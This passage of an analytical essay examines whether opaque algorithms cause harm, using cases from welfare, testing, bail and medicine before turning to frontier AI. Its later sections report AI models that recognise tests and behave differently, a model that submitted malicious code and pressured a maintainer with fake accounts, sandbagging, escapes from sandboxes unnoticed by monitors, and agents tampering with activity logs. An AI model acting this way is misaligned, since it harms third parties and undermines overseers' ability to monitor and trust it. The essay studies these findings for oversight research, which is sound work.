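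One example began in 2014, when journalists uncovered cheating on an English test for international students in Britain. The testing company, ETS, used voice recognition to find people who had taken the test for someone else. It classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office, which controls immigration, began cancelling visas although it lacked the expertise to check the results. Experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. If those rates applied to the roughly 33,900 invalid results, between about 340 and 10,200 would have been wrong.

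Raji and colleagues call the voice-matching system highly opaque. But a trial on recordings of known speakers would have helped the Home Office more than an explanation of each match, because it could have narrowed the range of estimated error rates before anyone lost a visa.

Validation also has to cover what people do with a prediction, because an accurate warning does little good if a school has no effective help to offer. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which data-driven advice to students raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. By contrast, a Wisconsin system that predicted which pupils would drop out seems to have had little or no effect on their success.

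### Flaws that a readable model can share

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) examine a narrower group of systems, those that use machine learning to predict a person's future and make decisions about that person based on the prediction. They checked eight such systems, including COMPAS and Upstart's lending model, for seven flaws. These include a poorly chosen prediction target, unequal errors between groups, and training data that don't match the place where the system is used. Only one of the seven, the lack of a proper way to contest decisions, depends much on whether people can understand the model.

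The Public Safety Assessment, a bail score with a published, readable formula, can have another of these flaws. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data behind the score. Suppose a score flags 60% of defendants who will commit a violent offence and 10% of those who won't. If 100 of 1,000 defendants will commit one, the score flags 60 of them and 90 others, so 40% of the flags are right. If only 10 will, it flags 6 of them and 99 others, so about 6% are right. A judge can't find this problem by reading the formula, because the formula is the same in both cases.

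Wang and colleagues report some evidence of every flaw in every system, but for more than half of these 56 findings the evidence is partial or circumstantial. They attribute this partly to companies that disclose little, so secrecy makes their conclusion harder to check, even though most of the flaws have other causes.

They propose that developers should have to justify such a system before using it, instead of leaving critics to prove it harmful. This would have put pressure on Epic, whose sepsis model they say was on sale from 2017, four years before the Michigan test. But their definition excludes hand-written rules, so the proposal would not have covered Robodebt. The case for shifting the burden of proof seems just as strong for an averaging formula like Robodebt's, which can put hundreds of thousands of people in debt.

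### Appeals and the cost of providing them

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that we should judge the whole institution that makes a decision, including its staff and appeals, because an algorithm's statistical properties reveal little about what happens to people. He attributes persistent harm to three causes: institutions that were already failing, a lack of explanations and appeals, and political disagreements that no fairness formula can settle. Public pressure has led some organisations to fix biased algorithms, but it has been much less effective at getting people a proper appeal.

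An agency that automates decisions saves more money if it makes appeals difficult, whether its software is a points score or a neural network. Suppose it automates 100,000 decisions and saves $20 on each, or $2 million in total. If 10% of people appeal and each review costs $150, the reviews cost $1.5 million. If only 1% appeal, they cost $150,000.

An appeal also fails if the reviewer can't question the result. Raji and colleagues describe a formula that Idaho began developing in 2011 to limit Medicaid support for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. When some people's support fell sharply, the state told the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho that the formula was a trade secret. A court ordered its disclosure, which revealed that the developers had thrown out two-thirds of their records because of errors and data that made no sense. The officials who reviewed appeals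 believed they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the formula.

The burden of proof can matter as much as the right to appeal. Robodebt recipients had to disprove debts from years earlier, and subpostmasters had to cast doubt on Horizon without access to its error logs. If the Post Office had needed to prove first that a shortfall was real, its lack of evidence would have protected the accused.

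### What the owner gains from errors

A system's owners have less reason to provide appeals or tests when its mistakes don't hurt them. Narayanan describes a video-interview tool that scored the same candidate much higher when journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Vendors of hiring tools advertise audits for bias, but he knows of none that have let independent auditors check whether their scores predict job performance. He suspects many employers don't mind, because ordinary interviews are unreliable too and the software saves money.

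Governments can have similar incentives. Raji and colleagues recount how Indiana's governor persisted with a $1.4 billion contract to automate welfare while application denials rose by 54%. Wang and colleagues classify that system as hand-coded rules, so technical opacity had little to do with its persistence. Secrecy can worsen these incentives, for the reasons Cofone and Strandburg give.

### Complexity, speed and scale

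Some failures leave no time for an appeal. In *Normal Accidents*, a book centred on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that complexity and tight coupling make major accidents likely. According to AHRQ's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary by an American health research agency, a system is complex when no single operator can immediately foresee the consequences of an action, and tightly coupled when a process must finish within a certain time once it has started. In a system with both features, small faults can combine and spread before anyone understands them.

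Perrow's complexity differs from technical opacity because it is a property of a whole arrangement of machines, people and procedures. The 737 MAX's control rule was short, but its effects depended on a faulty sensor and on pilots who had never heard of it, and it left them little time to react. The Swedish mammography system is much harder to read, but a radiologist can take a second look or ask a colleague. A readable rule can therefore be more dangerous than a neural network if it leaves people less time to intervene.

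Loose coupling gives people time to intervene, which helps only if somebody uses it. The Australian government could have paused Robodebt on any day for more than four years. Perrow warned that additional safeguards can cause new kinds of accident by adding complexity, so a second automated system that checks the first is not always an improvement. But his theory doesn't predict how often accidents will happen, and researchers who study high-reliability organisations argue that good management can keep even complex, tightly coupled systems safe.

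A mistake does more damage when a system affects more people, but it can also be easier to notice, as it was with England's exam grades. To notice it, people have to be able to compare their results, and Robodebt's recipients had no easy way to do that.

### Harm that somebody counts

Raji and colleagues suggest that AI failures are most visible in healthcare partly because medicine already had rigorous methods of evaluation. Transport similarly has accident investigators. Many known failures in these fields may therefore reflect better detection, and a welfare office may have no known failures because it never checked for them.

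Narayanan notes that bias is easier to measure in a central automated system than in the scattered decisions of many officials. But someone still has to measure it. Amsterdam tested whether its welfare fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Rotterdam, which used a model to score welfare recipients for possible fraud from 2017 to 2021, told reporters that it had never run code to test for this, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

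### Amsterdam's readable fraud model

Amsterdam began designing its model, Smart Check, in 2019. Caseworkers were choosing which welfare applications to send to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped that a model would send fewer people to investigators and find a larger share of real errors.

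Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine, a readable model much like the one Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia. The model gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 facts, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of registered addresses. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which could stand in for ethnicity. The city also consulted privacy officials, academics and the firm Deloitte, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

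A council that represented welfare recipients persuaded the city to use fewer variables but still opposed the project. The council wrote in March 2022 that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

According to Lighthouse Reports, the city trained the first version of the model on 3,400 past investigations, then tested it on recent applications without affecting the applicants.

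| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first two measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the third suggests the opposite. The city chose the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as others to be wrongly flagged.

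To correct this, the city gave less weight in training to past non-Western applicants who had deserved investigation and more to those who had not, and it did the reverse for Western applicants. The gap in wrongful flags almost disappeared, but the gap between parents and other applicants grew. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

The city then published an entry, *Researchworthiness*, in the national Algorithm Register. According to the entry, the model treats groups more equally than the existing process does on almost all sensitive characteristics, and it picks out cases better than staff do. The entry also describes three stages of human review after the model flags a case.

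In 2023 the city piloted the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Accounts differ on the dates and on whether caseworkers screened the same applications in parallel, but they agree on the results. The model sent more people to investigators and was no better than caseworkers at identifying those who warranted investigation. Its bias had also changed direction, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged and Dutch applicants more likely than others. In November 2023 the official in charge ended the pilot, which had cost roughly €500,000 plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

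The threshold for a flag was probably part of the problem. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so a threshold that suited the training data was too low for ordinary applicants. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but the low threshold doesn't explain why the bias reversed.

Some of the reversal may have been chance. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would be 18.3%, a gap of 3.3 percentage points. The margin of error for that gap is

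1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85/800 + 0.183 × 0.817/800) ≈ 3.6 points

so a model with no real difference between men and women could produce such a result. The city's stated reason for stopping still holds, since it could not be sure that the model did not discriminate.

The model's inputs were public, but nobody could tell from them whom it would wrongly flag. The city identified those people by counting outcomes, which would also have worked for a black box. The pilot limited the harm because it covered few people and somebody had the authority to end it. But ending it didn't make the process fair, because the city returned to caseworkers whose decisions, by its own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals.

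### Opacity can weaken the safeguards

Defenders of the original assumption could still argue that opacity makes these safeguards less likely to exist or to work. If so, comparing only systems with equally good safeguards would hide much of the harm that opacity causes.

Suppose 80% of transparent systems have a working appeal, but only 40% of opaque ones do. With an appeal, 5% of systems have a fault that lasts more than a year. Without one, 30% do. The shares of systems with a long-lasting fault are then

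transparent: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%

opaque: 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30% = 20%

Opaque systems have twice as many long-lasting faults as transparent ones, but a comparison limited to systems with appeals, or to systems without them, would show no difference between the two.

There is good evidence that secrecy makes errors harder to find and prove. Idaho's trade-secret claim kept people from discovering the faulty data until a court stepped in, and Glenn Rodríguez couldn't show how much a wrong answer had raised his COMPAS score. Lighthouse Reports fought for more than a year to get code and data in other investigations, while Amsterdam handed over its material at once.

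The evidence on technical opacity is weaker but supports the same conclusion about appeals. Wang and colleagues argue that complex models make it more expensive to explain decisions and review complaints, and Narayanan adds that a small gain in accuracy may not be worth the expense. In *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*, Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022) treat opacity as one of many risk factors, along with scale, accountability and whether people can opt out. They say that explainability can't make a system safer by itself but may help people find biases and misleading cues. The Swedish trial demonstrated that technical opacity is much less of an obstacle to outcome validation.

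The reply would justify limits on opacity if regulators couldn't secure the safeguards directly. If they can require tests and appeals and make owners pay for them, a complex model loses much of its disadvantage. Owners who dislike scrutiny may also choose both secrecy and weak appeals, in which case publishing the formula alone would change less than the example suggests. Nobody has measured how often comparable transparent and opaque systems have working appeals, so the size of this indirect effect is unknown.

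## What the evidence implies for frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as the language models behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Not even the engineers who build these models can trace their workings by hand, and developers usually keep the weights and training data secret. The Swedish mammography system and Waymo's cars are also opaque, but we know their records are good because cancers and crashes can be counted. Comparable counts are harder to obtain for frontier models and are sometimes less trustworthy.

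### What carries over from narrower systems

Some lessons apply to frontier AI with little change, including the value of a working appeals process and the danger when a system's owner gains from its mistakes. Lessons that depend on measuring outcomes apply less well.

A mammography system looks only for breast cancer, and a biopsy can show whether the system was right. Developers train a language model to predict text and then to give answers that people or other models rate highly. Users ask it for legal advice, computer code and comfort. No single outcome shows whether all those answers were good, and a low error rate in one use is weak evidence about the others.

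Frontier models also change too fast for anyone to follow up their results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 is dated 22 September. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next pair on 9 November. The Swedish trial followed women for two years. A frontier model tested for that long would be many versions out of date when the results arrived.

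Many of these models now work as agents, which carry out a task in a long series of actions with tools such as a web browser. Small risks add up over such a series. If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious mistake, independent of the others, a task with 1,000 actions has a chance of

1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 9.5%

of at least one. A person who supervises an agent may see only the finished work. A fault in a popular model also reaches all its users at once.

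### Models that notice tests

Outcome validation assumes that a system will behave in use as it did in tests. For a narrow system, this assumption can fail when conditions change. A frontier model can also recognise that someone is testing it, an ability called evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests frontier models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor these models are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says that in 96% of runs of one alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator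 was reading its thoughts.

A little arithmetic shows why this matters. The rate of misbehaviour that testers observe is

rate in tests = q × a + (1 − q) × b

where q is the share of tests in which the model suspects a test, a is its rate of misbehaviour when it does, and b is the rate when it doesn't. Suppose a is zero, b is 5% and q is 96%. Out of 1,000 tests, only 40 can reveal anything, and we would expect two incidents, a rate of 0.2%. If the model rarely suspects a test in ordinary use, the rate there will be close to 5%, or 25 times higher. More tests of the same kind would measure the 0.2% more precisely without revealing the 5%.

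But the 96% is a value for q, and it doesn't show that a and b differ, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and still act as it would have otherwise. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed its models' behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to score its audit transcripts from 1 to 10. 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5 scored 6 or more, which means that awareness of a test seemed to be connected to a concrete choice. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

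Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and gave it access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

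In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A model that mistakes the real world for a test may act as it would in a game. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to count bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

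Conventional software can recognise a test too. Volkswagen's diesel cars carried software that detected laboratory emissions tests and fully controlled pollution only while one was running. Researchers first exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road, without reading the code. Developers can likewise study how people and companies use their models in practice. But exhaust is easy to measure, while a subtle fault that an agent leaves in a large program may look like ordinary code.

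### What looking inside could add

We have no reason to expect the mammography system to behave differently in a trial than in ordinary use, because its designers trained it only to assess images, and trial images look like any others. A trial that counts the cancers the system catches and misses therefore gives a fair estimate of how it will do in similar clinics, and inspecting its weights would add little.

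A language model that always behaves well and one that behaves well only when it suspects a test can produce the same test results. Evidence from inside the model could distinguish the two. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found patterns of internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising a test, suppressed them and reran the tests. Some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. Suppressing the patterns lowered q in the formula without requiring a more convincing test.

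Suppressing a pattern may disturb other parts of the model, so some of the added misbehaviour could be a side effect. The researchers may also have missed some of the ways the model represents a test. Even so, a rough estimate of b is useful because ordinary tests provide almost no estimate of it.

### Two failures that their developers explained

Some failures of frontier models are less subtle. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. In its published account, OpenAI said the update had done well in its standard tests and users in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and went ahead. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

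The fault came from training. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed that this had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Even OpenAI found the cause hard to establish. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* quotes its statement that several changes "had looked beneficial individually" but may have tipped the balance toward flattery when combined. There was no written rule that someone could have read to find the fault. But the reward had a familiar flaw, since people often approve of answers that agree with them, and a test for flattery would probably have caught the problem before release.

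In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X. xAI blamed an update to the code around the model that put old instructions back into use for about 16 hours. One described Grok as not afraid to offend politically correct people. Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, so it echoed extremist users.

Anyone could understand these sentences, but xAI's engineers still had to remove parts of the instructions and test the results to find which ones caused the posts. The company had begun publishing Grok's instructions after an earlier incident that May, but this did little good because a code change could put different instructions into use. Staff in Boston similarly couldn't rely on their memory of the lead-test rule. Grok's training must have contributed to the posts too, since the instructions don't mention Hitler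 and might have made another model merely rude.

| | GPT-4o update | Grok posts |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause, according to the developer | A new reward in training | Old instructions in the code around the model |
| Could a person read the cause? | No | Yes, but not its effect |
| Tests before release | Passed, with none for sycophancy | None known for this change |
| Time until the developer acted | About 3 days | About 16 hours |

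Both companies acted quickly because the harm was public. Two incidents are too few to establish whether companies repair problems faster when the causes are readable, and both accounts come from companies with a reputation to protect.

### Audits for hidden objectives

A fault is harder to find when the model conceals it. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained a model to have such a fault. They first trained it on documents about 52 invented flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws and conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited other flaws from the documents that it had not been trained to exploit.

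Four teams who didn't know the objective had three days to find it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. Their methods included searching the training data, provoking behavior that revealed the objective, and using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into patterns that people can try to label. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its answers, and it failed.

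This is good evidence that secrecy makes audits harder. It is weaker evidence for the value of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, because the fourth team lacked the training data as well as the weights. The data included documents describing the invented flaws, so a team could find the answer there without understanding the weights. Training data may not describe a flaw that arises by accident.

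Later in 2025, Anthropic gave AI agents the same puzzle. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents found it in 42%. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty. The auditing agent did best with tools that used another model to write varied prompts for the model being audited. Tools that examine the model's internals helped in some cases but were less useful overall, and several that worked well on their own did not help the agent.

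*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), led by AISI, examined a different fault, sandbagging, in which a model does badly on some tests on purpose. One group trained models to sandbag, and a second group tried to identify them but couldn't do so reliably. Looking inside the models seemed more promising than studying their answers. Further training on a correct example restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved honest models too, which caused false alarms.

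In all these studies, the researchers had planted the fault, so they knew the right answer and could measure a success rate, which is impossible without it. It is unknown whether the rates apply to faults that nobody planted.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Many language models write out a chain of thought in ordinary language before they answer, which gives developers another source of evidence, one that a mammography system lacks. A person or another model can read it, but like the post-hoc explanations that Rudin criticised, it can leave out what influenced the answer.

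In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) tested 11 models in December 2025 on multiple-choice questions that contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer. One hint was a remark that a user who is usually correct believed the answer was B. When instructed only to reason step by step, the models mentioned the hint in 394 of 1,908 trials (20.7%). Among models with several hundred trials, the rate ranged from 2.0% for GPT-5.2 to 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

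This figure does not measure how often the models disclosed real influences, because many hints had no effect and left little to report. In the 3,819 trials where the instructions did not ask the models to look for hints, 2,101 responses gave the correct answer and 382 (10%) gave the hinted wrong answer, all without mentioning the hint. Those 382 responses should worry anyone who relies on a model's written reasoning, although some may have been ordinary mistakes.

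The exact rates are uncertain because a program looked for mentions by searching for words such as "hint" and "verified", and nobody checked its results by hand. In a follow-up with a wider range of hints, models mentioned between 36.4% and 71.8% of them, depending on the type.

Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning did not significantly change how often they reported hints. Telling them to look for hints and report them raised the rate to 100% in the main experiment, but with that instruction they also reported hints in 68.2% of trials that contained none. In another comparison, the instruction cut the share of correct answers from 43.6% to 27.7%.

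Newer models may write down less of their work. In the AISI tests that 凤凰网科技 describes, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any steps. Earlier models were limited to problems that would take the student about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

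AISI also asked models to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs overall. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

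In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these results, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that some of the properties monitors depend on are weakening faster than the team expected. Monitoring still helps when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. For example, OpenAI's agents have tried to tamper with records of their own activity, but their written reasoning showed what they were doing.

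### Secrecy and access for outsiders

Everything so far depends on who can see the reasoning, the training data and the records of use, and the public sees little of this material. The 2025 edition of the *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an academic project that scores what AI companies disclose, gave 13 companies an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. The researchers had changed some questions and added companies, so part of the fall may reflect the method. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models and with what effect. Outsiders would need the information on use and effects for outcome validation.

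After an incident, investigators need more specific material. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* lists three kinds: logs of what the agent read, wrote and did; documentation of the system and access to it; and information about the agent's tools. Suppose an email with hidden instructions tricks an agent into sending private files to a stranger. Investigators could use the logs to find which text the agent followed, the documentation to check whether a filter should have blocked it, and the tool information to determine whether the agent needed access to those files. They could do this without interpreting the model's weights, but only if the developer had kept the records and was willing to share them.

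Even a developer with every record can be slow to find a fault. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It did not find the fourth, from January 2026, until August, when it was collecting transcripts for the nonprofit evaluator METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

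The configuration mistake was simple, and the evidence was in readable logs for about seven months, so the delay had more to do with the volume of records than with technical opacity. Preparing material for an outsider led to the discovery, which gives the correction claim some support as it applies to secrecy.

Until recently, outside evaluators had much less access and information. For its September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) could use the model for ten business days and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, which could review and edit the summary. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model comes too late, because a model can do damage inside the company before release. It adds that many risks depend on the company's own procedures and that the model may recognise the tests.

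Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced employee-like access for six METR staff, who work with the company's internal tools, much as resident examiners work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Each has an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and Apollo may explain publicly what limited its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment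 Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

These arrangements reduce secrecy for a few specialists but don't reduce technical opacity. They are also voluntary, so a company could end them when the findings become inconvenient, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

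### Whether interpretability is necessary

Access to a model's weights is more useful if somebody can interpret them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that developers should be able to scan a model for faults much as doctors scan a brain. He hoped that such methods would reliably detect most problems by 2027, and he thought it unacceptable for people not to understand how very powerful systems work. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he placed interpretability alongside training, monitoring and legislation. He considered it especially valuable because it could suggest what a model would do in situations that nobody can test.

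Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gave the opposing view in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). Current methods leave part of a model's activity unexplained, so a search that finds no deception can't show there is none. Nanda doesn't think studying behaviour alone is reliable either, and recommends combining several imperfect safeguards. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December, his team dropped the goal of fully reverse-engineering models and proposed judging methods by whether they help with measurable tasks.

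By 2026 the two positions were closer than the titles suggest, since both called for several safeguards, but they still differ on how much interpretability can eventually deliver. How much interpretability adds in the meantime depends partly on whether safeguards miss the same dangerous models. If behavioural tests miss 20% of dangerous models, reading the models' reasoning also misses 20%, and the two fail independently, then 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of dangerous models escape both. But if models that recognise tests also keep signs of danger out of their reasoning, the same 20% may escape both. An interpretability tool that caught half of those would reduce the figure to 10%, while a better behavioural test might catch none of them.

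This supports Amodei's view that looking inside models is valuable, but also Nanda's modest expectations of what it can achieve. *AuditBench* supports Nanda's view for now, because an auditing agent did better by questioning models than by inspecting their internals. But its models, which hid planted behaviours, were not chosen for their ability to recognise a test, and inspection should have its greatest advantage with models that can. A fairer comparison would plant faults that appear only when a model does not suspect a test, withhold the training data from the auditor, and count how many faults each method finds.
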